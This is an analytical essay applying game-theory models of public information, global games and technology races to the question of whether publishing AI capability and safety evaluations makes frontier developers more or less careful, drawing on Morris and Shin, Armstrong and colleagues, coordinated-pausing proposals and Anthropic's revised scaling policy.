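When r equals r*, players use their information in the way that is best for society, and more precision always helps, whether the signal is public or private. When r is above r*, players rely too much on the public signal, and making it more precise can do harm. When r is below r*, they rely on it too little, so better public information always helps, but better private information can do harm by making their actions differ more. These results assume that players would choose the right action if they knew the state.

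Angeletos and Pavan's expression for the losses also implies that, with the signals used here, a more precise public score can do harm only if r is more than halfway from r* to 1. The table gives the average loss at r = 3/4 and β = 1, counting each unit of scatter as a loss of 1.

| Coordination society wants (r*) | No score | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
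| 1/4 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| 1/2 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| 3/4 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Developers in the third row still overreact because they want more coordination than society does, but even the vague score now leaves them better off.

An earlier paper by the same economists, *Transparency of Information and Coordination in Economies with Investment Complementarities* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2004), shows how r* can exceed r. In its model, each firm earns more from investing when others invest too. A firm that invests more raises the others' returns but ignores this when it decides, so firms coordinate too little, and r* is twice r. A more precise public signal can make total investment vary more from one case to the next, but it still raises welfare. Such swings are therefore poor evidence that a published score has done harm. More precise private information lowers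 welfare in this model if r is above 1/3 and the public signal is precise enough. At r = 0.4, the public signal has to be at least 1.8 times as precise as the private one.

### Safety work that protects everyone

Neither paper is about AI, so placing AI developers in this scheme takes some guesswork. The answer probably differs from one precaution to another.

Security is a good candidate for a high r*. If a thief wants the weights of any capable model and will take them from whichever company guards them worst, the danger depends on the least careful developer. Differences in protection then do a lot of harm, so a published result that moves all developers to roughly the same level may be worth having even if that level is slightly wrong. Safety research may also have a high r*. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that much of the benefit of AI safety research goes to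 companies that didn't pay for it, so companies probably do too little of it. If one company's research also makes its rivals' research more productive, the investment model applies, and everyone benefits when companies raise their efforts to match one another. But if it only lets rivals spend less on their own research, safety research is a strategic substitute and the model doesn't apply.

Developers may also need public information in order to slow down together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance and share the risk of a disaster. The firms find it harder to keep to a safe common pace when capabilities are hidden. Publishing capability evaluations would make this easier.

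The case for a low r* is strongest where harm adds up across companies. Suppose the goal depends only on the industry's average level of precaution, perhaps because every model contributes a little to the volume of fraud. Differences between companies then do no harm, since one company's excess makes up for another's shortfall. Morris and Shin find that a public signal does much more damage under a goal of this kind, because private errors largely cancel out in the average but the error in the public signal remains. With nine developers and the vague score of the running example, the squared error of the average would be 0.11 without the score and 0.87 with it.

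Some matching is plainly a contest. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a supplier of a language model and several companies that build competing products on it. Competition generally leads those companies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, which is consistent with rivals trying to outdo one another for customers. The supplier may spend too little, because it isn't fully paid for the benefits its safety work creates. Morris and Shin's assumption could therefore be roughly right for the companies selling products but wrong for the developer that supplies the model.

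Using a single r* also relies on the assumption that all developers carry equal weight. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (2025) instead models some players as influencing others much more than others influence them. This imbalance can be enough to reverse the welfare effect of public information. If most of the AI industry watches two or three leading laboratories, how those laboratories interpret a score may matter more than the industry's average r.

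### Knowing more about the prize

Developers may fall short of what society wants even when they know θ perfectly. One reason is the downward pull described in the previous section, which makes every developer slightly less careful than it should be. That shortfall is the same whatever the danger, so a better public score doesn't change it, and how r compares with r* still determines whether the score helps.

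The case for publishing is stronger when developers' precautions fall further short of what is best for society as the danger grows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many harms from AI fall on third parties, and that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are spread out, delayed or hard to trace. A developer held responsible for only part of the harm it causes will raise its precautions too little when danger rises. With better information, it will at least raise them at the right time, and each added precaution benefits society more than it benefits the developer.

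Information can also lead developers to behave worse if it is about something they value and society doesn't. Angeletos and Pavan give an example in which part of the private return to an activity comes at other people's expense. If that part is more than half, better information about the return lowers welfare, whether the information is public or private.

Suppose that AI developers choose how fast to push ahead. Speed k costs k²/2 and earns a private return of either 10 or 20 per unit, with equal probability. Four fifths of that return is business taken from others. If developers don't know the return, they choose a speed of 15, and society loses 67.5 on average. If they know it, they choose 10 or 20, and the average loss rises to 75. The loss rises because developers who know the return go faster when it is high, although most of it is no gain to society.

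Developers can learn about both a model's dangers and its potential earnings from a capability evaluation, such as one showing that a model can break into a hardened network. Publishing the result could help by informing them about the danger, but do harm by informing them about the earnings. Safeguard tests reveal less about potential earnings, so their results are safer to publish in this respect.

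Angeletos, Iovino and La'O (2011) found the same distinction in *Cycles, Gaps, and the Social Value of Information*, which replaces the beauty contest with a full model of the economy, with explicit households, firms and markets. Public information about technology and tastes always raised welfare, however strong the motive to coordinate, but information about shifts in monopoly power could lower it. When they matched the model to estimates for the United States, the helpful kind of information dominated. Their result doesn't carry over to AI developers, but it shows how much a conclusion can change once researchers specify where the coordination motive comes from.

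### A government that acts on what it knows

In the models above, the publisher can only release information. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, study a policymaker that sees a signal about the state and can both publish and act directly on the state's effects. A central bank acts directly in this sense when it sets interest rates. They find that such a policymaker should publish nothing, whatever the values of r and the precisions, as long as neither side is perfectly informed.

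To apply the argument to AI, suppose a government has a test result with a precision of 0.1, and each developer has private tests with a precision of 1. The government commits to covering 9.1% of the danger its own result indicates, perhaps by hardening the networks that an AI-assisted attacker would target. Developers know this rule but not the result. Because they can expect the government to deal with a small part of the danger, each developer provides 90.9% of the precaution its own tests call for. If the government's result is 8 and a developer's is 5, the government covers 0.73 and the developer 4.55. The total is 5.27, the same amount the lone safety chief would have chosen if she had seen both results.

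If the government acts on its result but keeps it secret, the average squared error is 0.91, the lowest anyone could achieve without pooling the developers' private results. If it neither published nor acted, the error would be 1.00. If it published, the error would be 1.33, and acting as well would not help, because developers could work out exactly what it would do and adjust their own precautions to offset it. Secrecy works because it gives developers nothing to coordinate on. James and Lawler reach the same conclusion with a payoff in which society wants more coordination than the players do, so Angeletos and Pavan's defence of publication doesn't rebut their conclusion.

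Their assumptions are demanding, though. They acknowledge that the policymaker is the only source of public information in their model, and that it can adjust its policy without any downside. The second assumption suits interest rates better than most other policy tools. A government would find it hard to keep an AI test result secret while acting on it. When the US Commerce Department ordered Fable 5 suspended, every developer could see from the order that officials were alarmed. Quiet work on a country's own defences fits the model better, but it can replace only some of the precautions that developers take.

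Withholding results has another disadvantage that James and Lawler's model leaves out. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that if evaluators disclose nothing, developers face no public pressure to fix serious problems. Developers in James and Lawler's model don't need that pressure, because they already want their precautions to match the danger.

Correcting developers' incentives may also bring the benefit without the secrecy. James and Lawler mention related work by Angeletos and Pavan on taxes that do this. If a tax or a liability rule removed a developer's private gain from matching its rivals, r would in effect fall to 0. Developers would then give the published score its proper weight of 9.1%, and the error would again be 0.91.

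## Can one published result move all developers at once?

Some decisions have only two options, such as whether to release a model this month or hold it back. If holding back benefits a developer only when enough rivals do the same, a small change in the evidence can switch the whole industry from one choice to the other.

### A game with two outcomes

Imagine nine developers, each with a finished model. By holding it back for more testing, a developer saves θ in expected accident costs. It also loses customers, but only to rivals that release, so it loses 1 if all eight rivals release and nothing if none of them does. If l is the share of rivals that hold back, then holding back rather than releasing is worth

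θ − 1 + l

θ is still how much precaution current models require, but it is now measured in units of the sales a developer loses by waiting alone. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, use the same payoff for investors deciding whether to invest in a project, and credit the two-player version to Carlsson and van Damme. Applying this payoff to AI developers extends Morris and Shin's work.

Suppose it is common knowledge that θ is 0.6.

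| Rivals holding back (out of 8) | Value of holding back |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.40 |
| 2 | −0.15 |
| 4 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.60 |

A developer should release if it expects all its rivals to release, and wait if it expects them all to wait. Everyone releasing and everyone waiting are therefore both equilibria, although every developer prefers that everyone wait. The same is true for any θ between 0 and 1. We can't predict from the theory which equilibrium will occur in that range, because either will occur if developers expect it. Above 1, a developer does better by waiting even if it waits alone, and below 0 it never does better by waiting.

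### How private doubts pick one outcome

Now suppose each developer knows θ only through its own test result x, which is typically off by 0.1. This is a *global game*, a coordination game in which each player has a slightly different noisy estimate of the state. Morris and Shin show that it has only one equilibrium, which they find by ruling out choices one step at a time.

A developer whose tests give a reading below 0 will release, whatever its rivals do. A developer with a reading of 0.05 knows that its rivals' tests also contain errors, so it estimates a 36% chance that any given rival has a reading below 0 and will release. Even if all the others hold back, it expects to lose 0.36 in sales to save 0.05, so it should release as well. The same reasoning applies to every developer with a reading below about 0.15. Everyone can predict that these developers will release, so any developer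 below 0.25 should release too. Repeating this reasoning raises the limit to 0.31, 0.36 and 0.40.

The argument also works downward from high readings. A developer with a reading above 1 holds back whatever happens, so a developer at 0.95 can expect enough rivals to hold back that it does too. The limit falls from 1 to 0.85, then to 0.75, 0.69 and 0.64. The two limits meet at 0.5, leaving only one strategy, which is to hold back if tests point to more than 0.5 and otherwise release. A developer exactly at 0.5 thinks each rival is as likely to be above the cut-off as below it, so it expects half of them to hold back, which makes the two options equally good.

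The cut-off stays at 0.5 no matter how small the errors are. If θ is 0.4 and every test is accurate to within 0.001, all nine developers know that they would each gain 0.4 by waiting together, yet they all release. Morris and Shin offer a shortcut to the same answer. Instead of going through all the rounds, each developer can assume that every share of rivals, from none to all, is equally likely to hold back, and do what is best on that assumption.

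### Adding a published result

Suppose an evaluator now publishes a result y. Each developer combines it with its own tests, in proportion to their precisions, and holds back if its estimate of θ is above some cut-off κ. A developer exactly at the cut-off expects its rivals' private tests to centre on κ as well. If y is higher than κ, it pulls their estimates up, so most of them will probably hold back. Working out that probability and setting the value of holding back to zero gives

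κ = Φ(g(κ − y)), where g = (α/√β) × √((α + β)/(α + 2β))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The more precise the published result, the larger g is, and the more strongly y moves the cut-off.

In the table, the true θ is 0.5 but the published result is 0.7, which is too alarming. Private tests are typically off by 0.1 (β = 100). Without a published result, half the developers would hold back on average. The third column shows how many would hold back if they used the result only to improve their estimates and kept the cut-off at 0.5.

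| Typical error of published result | Cut-off (κ) | Share holding back, result used only as evidence | Share holding back in equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No result | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 53% | 64% |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 63% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 69% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.00 or 0.99 | 98% | all or none |

A result with a typical error of 0.25 is much less precise than each developer's own tests. If developers treated it only as evidence, only about one in eight would change its decision. In equilibrium, however, nearly every developer that would otherwise have released holds back, because each lowers its cut-off when it expects the others to lower theirs. A result of 0.3 would instead lead nearly every developer to release. One published result can therefore move nearly the whole industry in either direction, even when the game has only one equilibrium.

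In the last row, where the published result is as precise as the private tests, the game can have more than one equilibrium. For any published result between about 0.25 and 0.75, there is an equilibrium in which every developer holds back and another in which none does. Only a result outside that range is alarming or reassuring enough to determine what developers do by itself.

### When expectations take over

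As κ rises, the left-hand side of the equation rises at a rate of 1, and the right-hand side never rises faster than g/√(2π). If g is at most √(2π), or about 2.5, the two sides can be equal at only one value of κ. If g is larger, some published results allow three values, but only the highest and lowest matter.

The standard version of this model has a slightly different payoff. Angeletos (2004), in *Morris-Shin and Global Games*, describes many players who choose whether to join an attack, for example on a currency. The attack succeeds only if enough of them join. He proves that the equilibrium is unique for every public signal only if

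α/√β ≤ √(2π)

The limit on α/√β is somewhat looser in the release game, between 2.5 and 3.5, because g is a little smaller than α/√β. If private tests are off by 0.1, expectations determine what developers do in this game once the published result is typically off by less than about 0.17.

The ratio contains a square root because it compares two distances. Raising y by one unit lowers the private reading that a developer needs by roughly α/β. How many developers this shift affects depends on the spread of private readings, 1/√β. Dividing the shift by the spread gives α/√β. If developers make their own tests four times as precise, an evaluator can make its published result only twice as precise before developers' expectations about each other determine what they do.

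Unlike the earlier formulas, this one depends on the scale. The limit of 2.5 applies when the range in which either outcome is possible runs from 0 to 1. On the earlier scale, with β = 1, the vague score (α = 0.1) would exceed the standard limit only if that range covered more than 25 points, while the precise score (α = 4) would exceed it once the range covered more than about 0.6 points. The vague score did harm and the precise one helped when precautions were graded, but when decisions are all-or-nothing, it is the precise score that can make the outcome depend on developers' expectations.

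Whether this is good for safety depends on what developers would have done otherwise. If θ is 0.3 and developers have only accurate private tests, nobody holds back, although each would gain 0.3 if all did. A precise public result makes a joint delay possible. If θ is 0.7, accurate private tests lead everyone to hold back, but with a precise public result they might all go ahead because each fears being the only one to wait. These payoffs cover only the developers. People outside the industry who would suffer from an accident would want a delay in more cases than developers do, so they have more to gain when a public result makes a delay possible at 0.3 and more to lose when it undermines a delay at 0.7.

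When both outcomes are possible, the evidence alone does not determine which one occurs. According to *Sunspots in Global Games*, public signals that contain no information about the underlying state can affect what players do if the game has several equilibria without those signals, but not if private signals guarantee a single equilibrium. When a precise evaluation result leaves both outcomes possible, a chief executive's remark or a confident headline could therefore determine which one the industry reaches, even though neither contains new information about the danger.

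Developers also produce public information themselves. In a 2007 talk, *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, Morris and Shin acknowledged critics' finding that public information arising within the game, such as market prices, can bring back multiple equilibria. A rival's postponed launch could play the same role in AI. In *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors* (2013), by contrast, players start with different beliefs about the state, and this disagreement can keep the equilibrium unique even when they all see a public signal. AI companies whose leaders hold very different views of the danger may be harder to move together than the basic model suggests.

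### Do people behave this way?

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, had students play a game of this kind with either public or private information. Their working paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), gives the details. The 345 participants in Frankfurt and Barcelona played in groups of 15. In each situation they chose between a safe option that paid 20 or 50 points and a risky one that paid Y points, but only if enough of the group chose it. Y was a random number between 10 and 90, and the higher it was, the fewer players the risky option needed to pay out. In some sessions everyone saw Y, while in the others each player saw only a private hint, a number within 10 points of Y.

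The risky option corresponds to holding back in the release game. If all players know Y, theory allows a wide range of switching points. With a safe payment of 20, for example, players could switch to the risky option anywhere between 20 and about 75. With private hints, theory predicts a single switching point. The table shows players' average switching point in the last four rounds of each stage, leaving out two sessions with experienced players.

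| Safe payment | Players needed when Y = 50 | Predicted, private hints | Observed, private hints | Observed, Y public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 5 | 32.4 | 29.8 | 26.3 |
| 20 | 8 | 41.8 | 42.0 | 37.8 |
| 50 | 5 | 61.0 | 55.2 | 53.0 |
| 50 | 8 | 66.0 | 57.0 | 52.6 |

The theory predicts much of the players' behaviour correctly. About 92% of the inexperienced players' choices fitted a sensible cut-off, and cut-offs rose when the safe option paid more or, with one small exception, when the risky one needed more players. With private hints, the prediction was close when the safe payment was 20, but players took the risk much more readily than predicted when it was 50.

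The theory's predictions are least accurate about the effect of public information. Cut-offs varied about as much between groups with public information as between groups with private hints, and they hardly changed within a session. If the outcome depended on expectations alone, similar groups might have settled on very different cut-offs, or changed them from round to round. When Y was public, a single value of Y cleanly separated failures from successes in 24 of 26 stages, compared with 9 of 24 when hints were private. Heinemann and colleagues conclude that public information should not be expected to be destabilising just because theory allows several equilibria.

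Public information made players bolder. Groups began to succeed with the risky option at values of Y that were 2.45 points lower on average, which made success about 3 percentage points more likely. Heinemann and colleagues note that earlier theory predicted the opposite, if public information is treated as very precise private information. For AI, this suggests that publishing a result may make a joint delay slightly easier to achieve.

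The experiment doesn't test the limit on α/√β, because no player had both a public and a private signal. The players also had a lot of practice, with 80 situations in each stage and feedback after every round on how many others had taken the risk. In the first round, only about 11 of the 15 players in an average group used a sensible cut-off. AI developers may have to decide whether to delay together only a few times, each time with different models and rivals.

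Past success also seems to help groups coordinate. Groups that started with the safe payment of 50 soon learned to coordinate at values of Y just above it. When the safe payment fell to 20, they switched at values about 5 points lower than groups that had started with 20. Heinemann and colleagues suggest that early success may have made players trust the group more. If so, developers that had managed a short delay together, and lost little by it, might find it easier to manage one where they lose more.

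### Agreeing in advance to pause

A published result is more likely to lead to a joint delay if developers already know how the others will respond to it. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme that would tell them. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
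3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer, possibly with outside help, investigates the failure and adds safeguards while the pause lasts.
5. Developers resume work only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

They describe four ways to run it, which differ mainly in who has the power to enforce a pause.

| Version | How rivals learn of a failed test | What keeps them to the pause | Who decides when to resume |
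| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary | Public announcement | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Agreement between developers | Notice from the developer | Monitoring by rivals and contractual penalties | Developers together |
| Shared auditor | Notice from the auditor | Monitoring by the auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | Notice from a regulator | Monitoring and fines by the regulator | The regulator |

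The voluntary version changes the release game only slightly, through public pressure that makes going ahead somewhat less attractive. Alaga and Schuett like this version least, because money and prestige may outweigh that pressure. If a contract instead makes a developer that breaks the pause pay a penalty p, the cut-off with private tests falls from 0.5 to 0.5 − p. With a penalty of 0.3, developers would hold back whenever their tests indicate a θ above 0.2. A penalty above 1 would make holding back the better choice at any θ above 0, whatever rivals do. Alaga and Schuett warn that a developer might still prefer to break the agreement and pay, and they suggest large penalties tied to revenue.

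The authors find the shared auditor particularly promising, and it could also provide common knowledge without publication. They suggest a standard clause in every contract that would let the auditor notify all the other developers of a failed test. Each developer could then be sure that its rivals had received the warning too, because their contracts would contain the same clause. An auditor could also ease the antitrust problem, since companies that agree among themselves to stop production may be breaking antitrust law. The authors suggest that developers could instead commit to pausing independently, without discussing it.

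Every version needs a clear definition of failure, which Alaga and Schuett leave open. The experiment offers some evidence that clarity matters. In at least 18 of the 26 stages with public information, groups seemed to settle on a value of Y at which the number of players needed dropped by one, perhaps because everyone could find it without discussion. A danger threshold written down in advance could help developers coordinate in the same way.

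Developers could also abuse a scheme that makes rivals stop. A leading developer could falsely report that its model had failed a test, to keep rivals from catching up, and one that is behind might want a pause so that it can catch up. Alaga and Schuett propose transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers as safeguards. They acknowledge that there was no empirical evidence for the scheme's benefits, but they cite a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that laboratories should pause if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities. A developer could agree with that and still doubt that its rivals would pause.

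Shevlane and colleagues give an example of one company's move pushing another to speed up. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept. ChatGPT was a product, not a test result, but they feared that evaluations could prompt a similar response.

### A promise that depends on rivals

Anthropic once promised to pause without any such condition. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, its earlier safety policy committed it to stop development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

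Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, it argues, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen. The policy now contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

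- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
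- If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The first two commitments roughly follow the logic of the release game. A company loses few customers by waiting if it has a clear lead or if all its rivals are careful. When a rival is close behind and not known to be careful, the policy doesn't require a delay, though Anthropic (2026) clarified with version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

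Under these rules, published evidence about competitors can trigger a delay that depends on them, but a published result about the danger of current models can't do so by itself. Proof that every competitor has strong safeguards would commit Anthropic to matching those safeguards, while a capability evaluation showing that a competitor has caught up could release Anthropic from a delay. If all nine developers made similar conditional promises, they could keep them either by all delaying or by all going ahead.

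An unconditional promise to hold back does more to persuade other developers. If one of the nine developers were certain to hold back, the cut-off for the other eight would fall from 0.50 to 0.44. If three promised, it would fall to 0.31. However, each company that promises loses 1 − θ if all its rivals release. These results give some support to thezvi's criticism, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic is giving up on hard commitments, although he approves of its honesty about doing so.

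The figures depend on rivals believing the promise. An Anthropic employee who pushed for the change writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions said it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A rival that had read those clauses had reason to doubt that Anthropic would hold back alone, so the old promise may have lowered its cut-off by much less than 0.06.

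## Do developers take more risk when they know how close their rivals are?

In the release game, all nine developers were equally advanced. In reality, some developers are ahead of others, and a published capability evaluation shows by how much. A developer that learns a rival is right behind it may cut its testing short to stay ahead, while one that learns it has a long lead can take its time. Researchers have modelled this as a race in which precautions slow a developer down.

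### Choosing safety in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out a model that later work builds on. In it, several developers compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The developer with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

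A developer's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The variable e, called *enmity*, ranges from 0 to 1. At e = 0 a developer doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A developer that drops every precaution raises its score by 1. If µ is 0.5, any developer can overtake any other this way, but if µ is 10, most gaps are too wide to close. As µ rises, the outcome of the race depends more on capability and less on dropping precautions.

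Armstrong and colleagues work out how much safety the winner chooses under three conditions. In the table, n is the number of developers and Δ is the winner's lead in capability over the runner-up. If a formula gives more than 1, the winner chooses full safety.

| What developers know | Winner's safety |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | µ/(en) |
| Only their own capability | c/(en − e + 1) |
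| Everyone's capability | Δ/e |

A developer that knows its own capability but not its rivals' takes more care the more capable it is. A highly capable developer will probably win even if it is careful, so its own AI is probably the one that needs to be safe.

When all capabilities are public, the leader has to consider whether the runner-up will try to overtake it. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing safety just below s − Δ, where Δ is the capability gap. Its AI then has about an s − Δ chance of working, and that chance is its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). Overtaking isn't worth it as long as s is at most Δ/e, so this is the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. If the two are equally capable, that level is zero.

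### Two developers, close together and far apart

The table shows the risk of disaster for two developers with µ = 2 and e = 1, at two pairs of capabilities and averaged over all possible pairs.

| Capabilities | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own | All are public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6 and 1.4 | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 1.6 and 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Average over all pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

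A leader with a capability of 1.6 chooses a safety level of 0.8 when it does not know its rival's capability. It lowers its safety level to 0.2 if it learns that its rival is at 1.4, and takes every precaution if it learns that its rival is at 0.4.

With these values, publication makes the race safer whenever the weaker developer has less than half the capability of the stronger one, which happens half the time. The average risk still rises because safety cannot go above 1. A lead of 1.2 makes the race no safer than a lead of 1, but any reduction in a small lead makes it more dangerous.

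Publication doesn't always raise the risk, as the next table shows for two developers.

| Importance of capability (µ) | e = 1, each knows its own | e = 1, all public | e = 0.5, each knows its own | e = 0.5, all public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 42% | 19% | 23% |
| 4 | 8% | 23% | 5% | 12% |

Publishing capabilities lowers the risk when developers are less hostile and can easily overtake one another by cutting corners, but raises it when capability matters more. If developers know only their own capability, the winner takes big risks only if it is weak, which requires all the others to be weak too. But if capabilities are public, the winner takes big risks whenever the runner-up is close behind.

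This difference grows with the number of developers. With nine developers, e = 1 and µ = 18, the risk is about 0.02% if each knows only its own capability and about 22% if all nine capabilities are public. It is very unlikely that all nine are weak, but fairly likely that the top two are close in capability.

Armstrong and colleagues find that the race is safest when no developer knows how capable any developer is, including itself. In 2013 they thought AI research was close to this condition, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers that test their own models today know much more about their own capabilities. Publishing the results lets their rivals know too, while keeping them secret still leaves each developer knowing its own.

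The model also leaves out the main purpose of a safety evaluation. The developers in it already know exactly how much risk comes with each level of safety, so they cannot learn from a test that their AI systems are more dangerous than they thought. Any good that publishing such a warning does would have to be weighed against the extra risk from racing.

### When a small lead doesn't guarantee victory

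In the model so far, the developer with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They model two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, such as advanced AI, but their equations suit two companies equally well. If kᵢ = cᵢ − sᵢ is the score of developer i, its chance of beating developer j is

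exp(mkᵢ)/(exp(mkᵢ) + exp(mkⱼ))

The *decisiveness* of the race, m, is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0, each developer has a 50% chance whatever its performance. A lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning at m = 6 and 88% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins, and the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

Luck makes cutting corners less tempting. Suppose two developers have the same capability, know it, and choose the same safety s. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by m/4 times that amount. Winning instead of losing is worth es to it, so the gain is mes/4. The loss is 1/2, because half the time it would have won anyway and now has a less safe AI. The two balance at

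s = 2/(em)

With e = 1 and m = 20, both developers choose a safety level of only 0.1, but at m = 2 or below they take every precaution even though they are tied.

Solving the same equations for developers with different capabilities gives the following risks of disaster when capabilities are public and e = 1.

| Decisiveness (m) | Equal capability | 0.2 apart | 1.2 apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
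| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 4% | 7% |
| 6 | 67% | 64% | 7% |
| 20 | 90% | 83% | 1% |
| No luck | 100% | 80% | 0% |

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe two opposing effects of making capabilities public. Developers compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut corners on safety if they learn they are close. Both effects are strong in a decisive race, as the last three rows show. In a less decisive race, the second effect weakens because close rivals have little to gain from cutting corners.

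Secrecy is also dangerous, because a developer that knows only its own capability, and knows that it is low, will assume that it is probably behind and take risks to catch up. When luck plays a part, such a reckless developer sometimes wins. In simulations with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public capabilities are safer than private ones when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6.

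The figure of 6 and the size of the harm both depend on the other values. In a race without luck, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of 49.5% under both conditions at µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, so publication would make almost no difference. With µ = 3, publication would double the risk, from 13% to 27%.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built up its own missiles rapidly. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The 1957 launch of the Sputnik satellite, a public demonstration by a close rival, led the United States to hurry its own satellite programme, which succeeded four months later. Both cases fit the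 theory, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and each has other possible explanations.

### How decisive is the AI race?

Nobody has measured m, how much a small lead helps a developer win, for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that m is low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works, and high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Frontier models mostly improve on earlier models, which suggests that m is fairly high. But a developer that leads on this year's tests can be overtaken next year, and several companies can sell capable models at the same time, so a small lead may not gain a developer much.

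In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that leading AI laboratories regularly publish results on capabilities and still invest a lot in safety research, contrary to the predictions of Armstrong and colleagues' model. This is some evidence against the extreme case, in which tied developers take no precautions. But the laboratories might have invested even more in safety if they had known less about one another.

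Decisiveness may also depend on what developers believe. The authors warn that hype about rapid, certain progress may raise risk unnecessarily. If a headline presents a narrow benchmark lead as a sign that one company is about to win, its rivals may respond to the headline rather than to the size of the lead.

### The developer that falls behind

When two developers learn that they are far apart, the leader is the main one to take less risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that, in a race without luck, the weaker developer chooses only 1 − e times as much safety as the leader, or a tenth as much at e = 0.9. This does harm only if the weaker developer wins, which sometimes happens when luck plays a part. These wins account for most of the 7% risk at m = 2 and m = 6 in the table above.

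The weaker developer's carelessness matters more if its AI can cause a disaster even when it loses the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues model this by making overall safety depend partly on the loser's. Each developer then gets less of the benefit of its own precautions and takes fewer of them. If winner and loser count equally and e = 0.9, developers that know nobody's capability choose 45% less safety than they would if only the winner's safety mattered, unless they would choose full safety anyway. In their simulations, risk also rises when capabilities are public. This version probably fits the AI industry better, since companies that are behind also release models.

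Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a simple race. Each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round.

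Players chose unsafe development about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, although the researchers had predicted more caution at 90%. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. Their rivals' actions mattered more. In an analysis of 338 participants, a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just done so. After two safe choices, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds by about a quarter, and each step behind raised them.

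Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and the effect of being ahead was barely significant. It did not hold for players who had just chosen unsafe development themselves. The researchers didn't vary how much players knew about each other, so the experiment cannot show whether hiding a rival's progress would have made players more careful.

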